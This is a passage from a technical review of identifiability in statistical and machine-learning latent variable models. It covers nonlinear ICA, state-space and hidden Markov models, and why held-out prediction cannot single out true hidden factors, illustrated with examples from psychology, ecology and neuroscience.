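Settings therefore transfer a little, but results also depend on the random seed, and there was no way to tell a good seed from a bad one on a new data set. The scores are also open to dispute. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the journal version of the study, reports that a representation can count as disentangled under one score but not under another.

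These experiments cover one family of methods on fairly simple images, so they don't show that unsupervised disentanglement never works. Other studies have recovered some factors in practice. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) mention a possible reason from Rolinek and colleagues (2019), who found that the standard methods work only when the encoder has to treat the latent coordinates as uncorrelated for each input. That restriction is a computational shortcut, so the successes may come from a crude approximation rather than from the model itself.

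Much of the work since then has studied what must be added to the model or the data instead of looking for a better penalty. Locatello and colleagues had suggested this direction and named grouping information, interaction and time as promising additions.

### Knowing which group each case came from

One addition is an auxiliary variable, u, something recorded about each case besides x, such as a class label, a time or a hospital. The factors must be independent within each value of u, and their distributions must change with u.

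Suppose pupils from three schools sit the same exams. Numerical ability (s₁) and reading ability (s₂) are normally distributed with mean 0 in every school. Both have variance 1 in School 1, but numerical ability has variance 4 in School 2, and reading ability has variance 4 in School 3. Because the exams are the same, the mixing function multiplies the probability density of a given pair of marks by the same factor in every school. That factor cancels when we divide the density in School 2 by the density in School 1, which leaves ½·exp(3s₁²/8). A pair of marks produced by s₁ = 0 is half as common in School 2 as in School 1, and one produced by s₁ = 2 is 2.24 times as common. An analyst can therefore work out s₁² for every pupil without knowing anything about the exams, and can use School 3 to work out s₂² in the same way.

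This rules out the twist. Twisting leaves a round cloud of points unchanged, but School 2's cloud is stretched in one direction, so twisting it makes its factors dependent.

The ratio gives only the square of each factor, and Hyvärinen and colleagues note that nothing more can be recovered in the simplest models. In general, *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* proves that the factors are identifiable up to reordering and a separate nonlinear change to each. If each of n factors has k parameters that vary across groups, the proof requires nk + 1 groups whose parameters differ in sufficiently varied ways. Five factors whose means and variances both change would therefore require 11 groups. One exception is Gaussian factors that differ between groups only in their means, where an ordinary rotation remains undetermined. The proof also assumes continuous data. A corrigendum withdrew the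 claim for discrete data because of an error in that part of the proof.

In a simulation with five factors and 40 groups of 1,000 observations, the resulting method, called iVAE, reached an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while an ordinary VAE and two of the disentanglement methods failed to recover them.

Researchers can test part of this assumption with data. They can easily check that the groups differ, and extra groups allow a further check. In the school example, the log ratio for a fourth school whose pupils also have normally distributed abilities with mean 0 must be a weighted sum of the log ratios for Schools 2 and 3, plus a constant. If it isn't, something in the model is wrong. But nobody can tell from the marks whether the mixing was the same in every school because, as in the one-exam example, a sharper exam and a more varied class can produce the same marks.

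### Using time

Darmois's construction treats the cases as separate, unordered draws. In a time series, each source must be independent of the others' past and future as well as their present, which adds many conditions. Ranks or twists that make two components independent at each moment will usually leave one component's current value related to the other's previous value.

Hyvärinen and colleagues describe two ways of using the sources' structure over time. Sources whose variance changes over time can be handled like the schools, with stretches of the recording as the groups. Sources with steady statistics are identifiable if they depend on their own past and this dependence is strong enough and sufficiently non-Gaussian. They can then be recovered up to their order and a separate increasing or decreasing transformation of each.

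It is easy to test whether the signals depend on their past and whether the recovered sources are independent of each other at various lags. As with the schools, the difficulty is that f must stay fixed. If an electrode slips halfway through a recording, the change in mixing can look like a change in the sources.

### Clusters in the factors

Auxiliary variables are not always available, and *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) does without them. It assumes that the factors form clusters, each with a normal distribution, and that the decoder is piecewise affine, meaning it consists of linear pieces, each with its own constant added. Many neural networks have this form, including ReLU networks. The clusters then play the role of an auxiliary variable that was not observed.

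*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* also shows that any model whose factors have the same distribution for every case is unidentifiable when the decoder is unrestricted. This doesn't contradict Kivva and colleagues' result, because they restrict the decoder.

When the mixing is nonlinear, stronger assumptions make more of the model identifiable. If the factors form clusters and the decoder is piecewise affine, the distribution of the factors is identifiable up to an affine transformation (linear mixing and a shift), so individual coordinates still have no meaning. If the factors are also independent within each cluster, and the ratio of variances between two clusters is different for every factor, the factors are identifiable up to order, scale and shift. For example, two factors with variances (1, 1) in one cluster and (4, 2) in another have ratios of 4 and 2. If a piecewise affine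 decoder is also continuous and maps no two points to the same output, the decoder itself is identifiable up to an affine transformation.

All of this requires a decoder that doesn't fold the latent space over on itself too much. Suppose the decoder takes the absolute value of a single factor. Clusters centered at −2, −1 and 3 then produce the same data as clusters at −2, 1 and 3, but no shift and rescaling turns one set into the other. The middle cluster is closer to the lowest one in the first set and closer to the highest in the second.

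When the mixing is nonlinear, an analyst can test much less with the data. An analyst can look for clusters in x, but a curved decoder could have created or distorted them. Kivva and colleagues point out that if the decoder is unrestricted, any two mixtures of normal distributions can explain the same data. They also say that the piecewise affine assumption describes the networks people fit and may not describe the process that generated the data.

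Relying on linear pieces has a further problem. The theorem excludes the twisted decoder because the twist is curved, but a ReLU network with enough pieces can approximate that curve as closely as we like. The data it generates will then be almost indistinguishable from the original model's data. The two models differ in principle, but it may take an enormous sample to prefer one. Kivva and colleagues leave open how large a sample is needed. In their 50 small simulations, the true parameters always gave the best fit, but these used one-layer networks and two or three clusters.

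### Limits on the mixing

The last approach restricts the mixing function f instead of the factors. Too strong a restriction rules out every nonlinear function. For instance, Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if f preserves small distances and angles everywhere, it must be a rotation or reflection plus a shift. Preserving angles while letting the scale vary from place to place still allows only a narrow class of functions. So researchers look for restrictions that exclude the twist but still allow realistic mixing.

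One candidate is sparsity, meaning that each measurement depends on only a few factors. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond*, require that for every factor, some set of measurements has only that factor in common. Suppose one exam draws on numerical ability and reading, another on numerical ability and memory, and a third on reading and memory. No exam measures a single ability, but the first and second share only numerical ability, the first and third share only reading, and the second and third share only memory. After a twist of the three abilities, each exam would generally depend on all three new factors. If the fitted model has no more dependencies of measurements on factors than the true one, and some technical conditions hold, the factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate nonlinear change to each.

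This result also allows noise that depends on the factors, but it requires the measurements to split into three groups that are independent of one another once the factors are known. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where this requirement fails. How deeply a patient breathes in during a chest X-ray may depend on lung disease, and it changes many parts of the image together, so the parts remain related even among patients in the same state of health. Li and colleagues prove that the factors are still identifiable as a set if the violation is small enough. If it is larger, they bound the error for the set but not for single factors. The size of the violation depends on the factors themselves, which nobody observes.

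Sparsity is similarly hard to verify. An analyst can find a sparse model that fits, but if every exam draws on all three abilities, the sparse model is wrong however well it fits. Zheng and colleagues write that most identifiability conditions in the literature are "not directly testable". They suggest adding measurements until the condition is likely to hold, which is reasonable when the researcher knows something about what each new measurement depends on.

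### Identifying distances instead of coordinates

Syrota and colleagues ask which relations between latent points stay the same across all the models that fit equally well, rather than trying to identify the coordinates themselves. Straight-line distance does not stay the same. In the twist example, the points (1, 0) and (2, 0) are 1 apart, but the twist moves them to (0, 1) and (−2, 0), which are 2.24 apart.

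Syrota and colleagues instead draw paths between the two latent points, decode every point along each path, and define the distance as the length of the shortest decoded path. Suppose the original decoder outputs the factors unchanged, so the data points are (1, 0) and (2, 0) and the distance is 1. In the twisted model, the shortest path between (0, 1) and (−2, 0) is a piece of a spiral, but it decodes to the same straight segment, so the distance is also 1. Syrota and colleagues prove that any two models with the same observed distribution give the same distances, provided the decoders are smooth, never map two latent points to the same data point, and cover the same set of possible data. Angles and volumes measured on the decoded data are identifiable too. Straight-line distances in the latent space are identifiable only if the decoder does not bend that space, which rules out most interesting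 models.

To test this, they trained 30 models with different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. On three classes of handwritten digits, where the model met all the assumptions, the new distances varied less than straight-line ones (t = −8.64). On photographs of faces, they used an ordinary VAE, which doesn't guarantee that different latent points give different images, and the difference was even clearer (t = −22.33).

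The method needs no labels and no change to training, although each distance requires solving an optimization problem. The distances also depend on how the analyst measures distance in the data. For images, counting pixel differences gives different latent distances than another measure of similarity would. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with natural units, but this argument is more convincing for laboratory measurements than for photographs.

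This distance is the length of a path along the surface on which the decoded data lie. It is identifiable because it depends on the data and not on the coordinates a model assigns to them. A biologist can therefore use it to find which cell types are close together, but not to show that one coordinate represents age and another disease, because the method provides no preferred set of axes.

### When the remaining ambiguity is tiny

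The other recent approach is to accept that a model is not identifiable and examine how far apart the equivalent models are. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study yes-or-no data, such as right and wrong answers on a test with p questions. The probability of a right answer to question j is f(βⱼ + αⱼ·z), where z holds the pupil's abilities, βⱼ sets how easy the question is, αⱼ sets how strongly it depends on each ability, and f is a known S-shaped curve. The analyst does not assume a shape for the distribution of abilities and has to estimate it along with the other parameters.

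They first show that exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of α and β. Any sufficiently small change to these parameters can be offset by a change in the distribution of abilities that keeps the probability of every pattern of answers exactly the same. This is partly because a test with six questions, for example, has 64 possible patterns of answers and so gives only 63 independent probabilities, while the distribution of abilities can take infinitely many shapes. Fixing the distribution's mean and variance, or any finite number of its higher moments, doesn't restore identifiability.

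Their second theorem shows that, apart from rotation, two equivalent settings of α and β can differ by at most C·exp(−c(log p)²), where C and c are constants. If both constants were 1, the bound would be 0.005 for 10 questions and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100. The theorem doesn't give the constants' values, so it can't be used to work out how many questions a particular test needs, but the simulations suggest that very few are enough in simple cases. With one ability and six questions, the loadings could be rescaled by only about one part in 10³⁴ before the distribution of abilities could no longer compensate. The ambiguity was larger with three abilities, but it also shrank quickly as questions were added.

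At that size, the ambiguity is negligible compared with ordinary sampling error, so a researcher can reliably estimate the parameters of a model that is not strictly identifiable. The distribution of abilities is harder to determine because its ambiguity is of order 1/√p, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. The researcher also has to know the number of abilities in advance, because a slightly different distribution of abilities can account for the effect of a weak additional ability.

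These results depend heavily on the model's form, in which each question responds to a weighted sum of the abilities through a known curve. The abilities are then determined only up to a rotation, because a twisted version of them would not fit that form. When the decoder is a flexible neural network, the twisted version fits just as well, and the theorem gives no bound on how different two equally good models can be.

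## Why is the hidden state of a state-space model known only up to a change of coordinates?

A time series can help to identify mixed sources if each source follows its own past and the sources don't influence one another. But many researchers collect time series precisely because they expect the hidden quantities to interact, as brain areas or animal populations do. They usually fit a state-space model, in which a hidden state evolves step by step and produces the observations. (A family of neural-network architectures has the same name, but it is a different subject.) The standard version is linear and Gaussian:

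z′ = Az + w
y = Cz + v

Here z is the current hidden state and z′ is the state one step later. The dynamics matrix A describes how each part of the state affects every part at the next step, and the matrix C turns the state into the measurements y. The process noise w, with covariance matrix Q, disturbs the state, while the measurement noise v, with covariance matrix R, affects only the measurements.

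Let T be any invertible matrix, and take Tz as the new hidden state. Multiplying the equation for z′ by T, and inserting T⁻¹T (which changes nothing) in front of z, gives

Tz′ = (TAT⁻¹)Tz + Tw
y = (CT⁻¹)Tz + v

Multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix T gives a new state that follows a model of the same form, with dynamics TAT⁻¹, measurement matrix CT⁻¹ and process noise covariance TQTᵀ. The measurements y do not change, so both models give every data set the same likelihood. Engineers call this change a similarity transformation. A model with ten hidden states leaves all 100 entries of T free, whereas factor analysis with ten standardized factors leaves only the 45 angles of a rotation free.

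### One mood diary, four explanations

Suppose a patient rates their mood every day, and the rating (measured from its average) is the sum of a slow state s and a fast state f. Each day the slow state keeps 90% of its value, the fast state keeps 50%, and each receives an independent shock with variance 1. So A has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and C = [1 1]. If T has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the new states are m = s + f and f. The new A has the rows (0.9, −0.4) and (0, 0.5), and the new C is [1 0].

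| Explanation | Hidden states | Their values the next day, before shocks | Rating | Shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate states | s; f | 0.9s; 0.5f | s + f | Independent |
| The fast state lowers mood | m = s + f; f | 0.9m − 0.4f; 0.5f | m | Correlated |
| The slow state raises mood | s; m = s + f | 0.9s; 0.5m + 0.4s | m | Correlated |
| Two states suppress each other | a = (s + f)/√2; b = (f − s)/√2 | 0.7a − 0.2b; 0.7b − 0.2a | √2·a | Independent |

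If s and f both start at 1 and there are no shocks, all four versions give ratings of 2, 1.4 and 1.06 on the first three days. But a psychologist would describe the versions differently. In one, the hidden states never interact, and in another, a passing feeling lowers the next day's mood. The diary cannot show whether one state influences the other, which way the influence runs, or whether it is positive or negative.

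The difference would matter to someone planning a treatment. Suppose a drug could set the fast state to zero on the second day. If the two states are separate, the rating that day would fall from 1.4 to 0.9. If the fast state lowers mood, the rating would stay at 1.4 that day and would be 1.26 on the third day, instead of 1.06 without the drug.

### What every version has in common

Some properties of the model do not depend on the choice of T. The eigenvalues of A give the rates at which the model's basic patterns fade. A and TAT⁻¹ always have the same eigenvalues. All four versions of the diary have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, including the one with mutual suppression, where they are 0.7 + 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.2. A psychologist can therefore report that one component of mood takes about 6.6 days to halve and another takes one day.

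The covariances of the measurements over time are the same too. In the diary, the covariance between today's rating and the rating k days later is 5.26 × 0.9ᵏ + 1.33 × 0.5ᵏ, or 5.40 after one day and 4.60 after two. The variance and the covariances at all lags completely determine the distribution of a Gaussian series with mean zero, so the data contain no other information about the model.

They also determine the smallest number of hidden states that can produce the data. With only one state, the covariance would shrink by the same factor each day. In the diary the factor is 0.85 from the first day to the second and 0.87 from the second to the third, so one state isn't enough. There is no largest number, because an analyst can always add a third state that never affects the rating, with any eigenvalue. So the eigenvalues are only meaningful for the smallest model that reproduces the data.

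This ambiguity does not harm forecasting. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that either issues its own forecast or defers to an expert. Its predictions and choices don't depend on the coordinates of the state that the experts share, so its users don't need to know which coordinates are right.

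### Conventions that narrow the choice

Analysts often remove part of the freedom by requiring Q = I, so that the shocks are independent and have variance 1. Any T that preserves Q = I must satisfy TTᵀ = I, so it is a rotation or a reflection. Factor analysis has the same ambiguity. In the diary example, requiring Q = I still allows both the version with separate states and the version with mutual suppression, which differ by a rotation of 45°.

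Requiring A to be diagonal is another convention. Whenever its eigenvalues are real and distinct, some T makes A diagonal, so a diagonal A is not evidence that the states don't interact. The requirement is a substantive assumption only when combined with independent shocks. The states are then independent sources with different autocorrelations, which can be identified from their dependence over time up to order, sign and scale.

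Even the size of one state's effect on another depends on the units chosen for the states. If the analyst measures mood in units a tenth the size, the effect of the fast state on mood changes from −0.4 to −4. *Ordinal Outcome State-Space Models for Intensive Longitudinal Data* deals with this by fixing the overall variance of the states at 1, which makes estimates of A directly comparable between measurement models.

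When there are fewer measurements than states, fixing A and C doesn't determine the noise. For example, the two mood states could stay separate while their independent shocks of variance 1 are replaced by correlated shocks, with variance 0.924 for the slow state, 0.7 for the fast one, and a covariance of 0.22. The ratings would have exactly the same covariances at every lag, because these depend only on each state's covariance with the sum s + f, which doesn't change. The diary therefore can't be used to tell whether the same events disturb both states. This extra freedom generally disappears when there are at least as many measurements as states.

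### Hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state is one of a fixed list of possibilities instead of continuous numbers. Suppose a collar records whether an animal moved in each hour. The animal is either resting, when it moves in 10% of hours, or foraging, when it moves in 80%. Each hour, a resting animal starts foraging with probability 0.1, and a foraging animal goes back to resting with probability 0.2.

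The states' labels are arbitrary, like the order of the sources in ICA, and swapping them is just as harmless.

Splitting a state can mislead more. Suppose foraging is split into two states, F1 and F2, and that in both the animal moves in 80% of hours and goes to rest with probability 0.2. From F1, it might stay with probability 0.7 and switch to F2 with probability 0.1, or stay with probability 0.1 and switch with probability 0.7. No recording could distinguish these cases, because nothing the collar records depends on which foraging state the animal is in. An ecologist who fitted three states might still give F1 and F2 different names. Someone who generates data from one hidden Markov model and fits another to them can at least count such duplicates, because the true number of states is known.

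The data can reveal a split if the two states end at different rates, but may still not determine how the animal passes through them. Suppose half of all foraging trips are of a long kind, which ends with probability 0.1 each hour, and half are of a short kind, which ends with probability 0.5. Now suppose instead that there is only one kind of trip, which begins with an opening phase. Each hour in that phase, the trip ends with probability 0.3, moves into a lasting phase with probability 0.2, or remains in the opening phase. The lasting phase ends with probability 0.1 each hour. Under both descriptions, 70% of trips last more than one hour, 53% more than two and 42.7% more than three, and the percentages also match for every longer duration. So the collar data cannot show whether the animal makes two kinds of trip or one kind with two phases.

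These examples require states that can't be told apart from their observations. Relabelling the states is the only remaining ambiguity if the number of states is known, the transition matrix is invertible, and no state's emission probabilities are a weighted combination of the other states'.

### Process noise or measurement noise?

Even a model with one hidden state, which cannot be rotated, can be very hard to estimate. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, studied a model that ecologists use for animal movement and population size. At each step, the state keeps a fraction ρ of its value and receives process noise with standard deviation σ_η. Each observation is the state plus measurement noise with standard deviation σ_ε.

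If ρ is zero, the state has no memory. The observations are then noise with variance σ_η² + σ_ε², and the data can't show how much of that total comes from each source. If ρ is not zero, the model is identifiable, because only process noise affects later observations. But this effect can be very small. Auger-Méthé and colleagues set ρ = 0.7 and σ_ε = 0.1. With σ_η = 0.1, consecutive observations have a correlation of 0.46. With σ_η = 0.02, the correlation is only 0.05, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.1 for a correlation estimated from 100 observations.

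Auger-Méthé and colleagues simulated 200 series of 100 observations for each of seven values of σ_η. They compared the error in the estimated states when the parameters were estimated with the error when the true parameters were known. Estimating the parameters made the error 50% larger in 29.6% of the simulations. The problem was worst when measurement noise was larger than process noise, which is when ecologists most need a state-space model. In a sample of the bad cases, the likelihood was flat in places and sometimes had two peaks. The estimated measurement noise was often close to zero, which made the estimated states almost identical to the raw observations.

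Fixing σ_ε at its true value reduced the share of bad cases to 5.0%. Using series of 500 observations also helped but did not eliminate the problem. A Bayesian method also gave biased estimates, and the bias was harder to notice because the estimates no longer piled up at zero.

Auger-Méthé and colleagues noticed the problem in data on 15 polar bears in the Beaufort Sea. A bear's daily displacement is the sum of its own movement and the drift of the ice, and the data on ice drift contain large errors. For three bears, the model estimated an error close to zero, although there was no reason to think that these bears had used different ice. The model therefore attributed almost all of the mismatch between bear and ice to the bears' own movement, and its estimates of voluntary movement for these three were at the high end. An ecologist would have concluded that they spent more energy. One remedy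 is to estimate a single measurement error for all the bears, using the outside knowledge that their measurements have something in common.

### When time narrows the ambiguity

In the mood diary the dynamics were linear. In a nonlinear state-space model, the next state is a curved function of the current one plus noise, and the measurements can also be a curved function of the state. The distance-dependent twist, which cannot be detected in unordered data, might therefore seem possible again.

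The way the hidden state changes over time can rule out nonlinear distortions of it. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) prove that a nonlinear state-space model is identifiable up to an affine transformation (an invertible matrix and a shift) under four conditions. The process noise must be Gaussian with the same covariance everywhere, different states must give different noise-free measurements, and the model's functions must be smooth. There must also be at least one value of the current state at which a small change in any direction changes the next state.

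The states that might follow a given state form a Gaussian cloud, which has the same shape wherever the system starts. A twist bends clouds far from the origin into crescents, which aren't Gaussian, so the twisted model breaks the assumptions. An affine transformation changes every cloud in the same way and keeps it Gaussian. If the next state didn't depend on the current one, there would be only one cloud, and the twisted model would satisfy the assumptions again. The theorem therefore requires the next state to depend on the current one somewhere.

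Setting Q = I then reduces the matrix to a rotation or reflection. Tolle and colleagues point out that time alone cannot remove this last freedom if the states influence one another and the process noise is Gaussian with constant variance, which is the standard assumption. Their survey of earlier theorems gives several conditions that do remove it:

- If the process noise is independent for each state and not Gaussian, a rotation makes the shocks dependent, as it does for the sources in ICA.
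- If the noise variances change between regimes, and by a different factor for each state, the regimes play the part that the three schools played in nonlinear ICA.

An analyst who knows of no such feature needs a different experiment. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models* (Nejatbakhsh and Wang, 2025) introduces interventional state-space models, which use the effects of stimulating the system to fix the axes.

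### Three theories of how a brain decides

An affine change of coordinates moves the states at which a system is at rest, but it can't create or remove one, or make a stable one unstable. So if such a change were the only problem, neuroscientists could at least tell what kind of system they were studying.

Researchers disagree about which of three mechanisms a brain area uses to build up evidence for a choice, and Tolle and colleagues write that all three can produce indistinguishable trajectories. The first is a leaky system that returns to one resting point (a point attractor) unless inputs push it away. The second can hold any value it reaches along a line of resting points (a line attractor). The third has two resting points, one for each choice, and moves towards one of them. In the version of the third that they simulated, the decision variable x changes at a rate of −0.6x³ + 2x + 0.1,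 so it settles near 1.85 if it starts above about −0.05 and near −1.80 if it starts below.

They can do so because the experimenter usually doesn't measure what the rest of the brain sends to the area. Suppose the average activity over many trials is 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four successive steps.

| Circuit | Share of activity kept at each step | Inputs that produce the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 80% | 1; 1.2; 1.4; 1.6 |
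| Perfect integrator | 100% | 1; 1; 1; 1 |
| Unstable, as between two resting points | 120% | 1; 0.8; 0.6; 0.4 |

All three circuits fit perfectly, but variation between trials can help distinguish them. If activity on one trial is 0.5 above average at the first step, it will be 0.26 above at the fourth step in the leaky circuit, 0.5 above in the integrator and 0.86 above in the unstable circuit. This comparison assumes that the input is the same on every trial. If the input drifts slowly from trial to trial, deviations last longer than they would from the circuit alone, and a leaky circuit can look like an integrator.

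All three may also be wrong. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) inferred the dynamics from neural recordings and found that the existing hypotheses did not describe them well. Average activity first moved along a nearly straight line, but the line was not an attractor, since individual trials diverged from it. Inputs dominated early in the decision and the circuit's own dynamics dominated later. The divergence from a line holds in any linear coordinates, but the comparison between the strength of inputs and the strength of internal dynamics may not, because rescaling an axis can change which of two movements in different directions is larger.

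### Recording only part of the system

The eigenvalues of A are the same in all models that reproduce the data exactly with the fewest possible states. Fitted models often have fewer states than the system they describe, and then their eigenvalues can be wrong.

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that add up a signal over time (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs*, 2024). One was a line attractor, and the other was a feedforward chain, which remembers a signal by passing it from one stage to the next, so all the eigenvalues of its connection matrix are zero. They then fitted a linear state-space model to 5% of the neurons in each circuit. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both looked like line attractors. In each model, the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, and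 some neuroscientists count a ratio of 2 as a sign of a line attractor.

For the chain, the slow pattern was an artefact. A long chain can hold a signal for as long as the signal takes to pass through all the stages, but a small model can hold it only in a pattern that fades slowly. Qian and colleagues proved that if the number of recorded neurons stays fixed while the chain grows, the largest eigenvalue of the fitted model approaches 1, the value of a perfect line attractor. The reverse error did not occur, since the models recovered real line attractors even from 5% of the neurons. The usual rule for choosing the number of states makes a false line attractor more likely, because it picks the smallest number that explains a set share of the variance, which would be at most two for these circuits.

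### Right states, wrong laws

When researchers know the true hidden states, as in a simulation, they can look for the change of coordinates that links them to the learned ones. A good match does not guarantee that the learned dynamics are right. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) tested this in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, using the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a nerve cell, in which three hidden gates, n, m and h, control the currents through the membrane. They trained models only on simulated currents and voltages, then fitted a formula that translates the learned states and the voltage into the gates.

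When the experimenter controlled the voltage, the formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the gate m (R² > 0.99). But voltage alone already explained 97.6%, so the learned states added little. The learned model's rate of change for m also agreed poorly with the true equations. Zang and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to the gate's speed. An error e in the gate's value contributes an error of e/τ to its rate of change, where τ is the time the gate takes to respond. The same error in value therefore produces a fifty times larger error in the rate for a gate that responds in 0.1 milliseconds than for one that takes 5 milliseconds. The test itself was sound, because a set of coordinates known to be correct passed it for m.

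The accuracy of the translation also depended on the kind of stimulation. With three learned states, the formula recovered the gates with an average R² of 0.995 on the kinds of stimulation used in training, but only 0.378 on new kinds. With six learned states, twice the true number of gates, the average R² on new kinds rose to 0.841.

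## Why can accurate prediction not single out the right factors?

In a simulation, researchers can compare learned states with the true ones, as Zang and colleagues did for the gates of a nerve cell. In real data nobody knows the true states, so most researchers use held-out prediction instead. They fit the model to part of the data and add up the log-probabilities, log P_θ(x), that it gives to the rest. This total is called the held-out log-likelihood, and a higher value means better predictions.

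Observationally equivalent settings always get the same total score, however much data the researchers hold out. For example, the four explanations of the mood diary predict tomorrow's rating, next year's ratings and any other patient's diary equally well.

If a model with two hidden states predicts new ratings much better than a model with one, that is a good reason to believe in a second state. But it is weak evidence about what the two states do, because all transformed versions of the two-state model predict the ratings equally well while giving the states different roles.

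### Small gaps in prediction, large gaps in the factors

Models that are not equivalent can predict almost equally well. If the data come from one of two models, the expected gap between their held-out log-likelihoods is the number of observations times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The table uses the two coins from the start of the report. In the first comparison, the true probability of heads is 0.50 and the other model's is 0.51. In the second, a computer simulates the coin, and the table compares the settings (1, 1) and (3, 3).

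| New tosses | Expected gap, 0.50 against 0.51 | Chance variation in that gap | Gap, (1, 1) against (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 20 | 0 |

With enough tosses, held-out prediction finds the better model in the first comparison. With fewer, the choice is largely luck. This matters because models that predict almost equally well need not have similar hidden quantities.

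Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee similar internal representations. Their result covers a family of networks that includes image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. These networks are not strictly unsupervised, since they predict a label or the next word, but nobody observes their internal representations either. Each network maps an input to a point and gives a label a higher probability the better that point lines up with the label's own position. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their points and labels are varied enough, their points differ only by an invertible linear transformation. This guarantee does not hold when the probabilities are only almost the same, however small the KL divergence between them.

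Suppose one network places pictures of cats to the north, dogs to the east, trucks to the south and ships to the west, and a second network swaps dogs and trucks. Both networks can label a picture of a cat correctly with 99.99% confidence. They differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.01%, since the first gives more of it to "dog" than to "truck" and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence between their predictions is then about 0.0005. Yet no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other, because cats are opposite trucks in the first network and opposite dogs in the second.

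In a simulation of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a similarity score that would be 1 for linearly related points never rose above 0.001. They also trained an image classifier twice on the same photographs. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The classifier result is weaker evidence, because the networks had only two internal dimensions and often disagreed about individual pictures. In other tests, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be smaller in large models.

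### Many landscapes, one score

A difference in predictive accuracy can also be too small to detect with the data an experiment provides. Genkin and Engel (2020) studied this in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, using simulated spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. In their model, a hidden state moves at random through a landscape of hills and valleys, called a potential, and a neuron's firing rate depends on where the state is. Each valley is an attractor, so a neuroscientist would interpret the landscape by counting its valleys.

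Genkin and Engel generated spikes from a known landscape and then tried to recover it by changing a fitted landscape in small steps that each raised the likelihood. At some point the fitted landscape closely matched the true one, but with further fitting it developed extra features that came from noise in the spikes. The usual safeguard is to stop where the likelihood of held-out data is highest, but that likelihood rose quickly and then stayed almost flat for a long time while the landscape kept changing. Spikes simulated from the overfitted landscapes had almost the same averages and correlations as spikes from the true one.

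Genkin and Engel repeated the simulation with new spikes from the same true landscape. In some repetitions the model with the best held-out score matched the truth, and in others it had spurious features. The held-out data also contain noise, and on a plateau that noise determines which model scores best. When they used fresh data at every step of the fitting, which imitates an unlimited supply, they recovered the true landscape reliably. The models are therefore distinguishable in principle, like the coins with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51.

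Their remedy relies on the fact that true features should appear in every sample of the data, while noise differs from sample to sample. Genkin, Hughes and Engel (2021), in *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories*, describe the steps:

1. Split the trials into two halves and fit a series of models to each half separately.
2. Measure the complexity of every model. A flat landscape has little complexity, and each added hill or valley raises it.
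3. Compare models of equal complexity from the two halves. This matters because the same feature can appear early in one fit and late in the other.
4. Choose the highest complexity at which the two halves still agree, up to a set threshold.

In simulations, the models chosen in this way agreed well with the truth.

Genkin and Engel then applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys that were keeping their eyes on a fixed point. The neurons switched irregularly between strong and faint firing. Earlier researchers had fitted one model with two distinct states and another with smooth fluctuations, and both could divide the recordings into strong and faint periods. The models with the best held-out scores differed between the full data and its two halves. The models chosen for consistency agreed, and their landscapes had two valleys, which suggests that the neurons jump between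 two fairly stable states. Because the true landscape is unknown, the best support for the result is that the method worked in simulations and gave similar landscapes for different recording channels.

In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) used the same remedy on neurons involved in decisions. A few of the selected models still overfitted and predicted reaction times of about 10 milliseconds, when the monkeys took about 500. Those models had similar likelihoods on training and held-out data, so the standard check would not have detected the overfitting.

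Consistency between halves is unlikely to help if the model's assumptions are wrong, because both halves are then fitted with the same mistake. For example, in the 2021 study's simulated task, a trial ended as soon as the hidden state reached one of two boundaries, which stood for the two possible choices. When the fitted model left out this rule, the fitted landscape had a large hill near one boundary that the true landscape lacked. Under the faulty model, the landscape with the false hill had a higher likelihood than the true one.

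### Predicting neurons from other neurons

A harder kind of held-out prediction withholds neurons as well as trials. The researcher trains a model on all the neurons, then has it predict the firing of some neurons in new trials from the firing of the others. Neuroscientists call this co-smoothing. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2021) made it the main score of a public benchmark, and *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (2026) still uses it.

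The score is the model's improvement in log-likelihood over a forecast that always predicts each neuron's average firing rate, divided by the number of spikes. For example, if a neuron fires three times as often in the first half of a trial as in the second, a model that predicts both rates correctly scores about 0.19 bits per spike.

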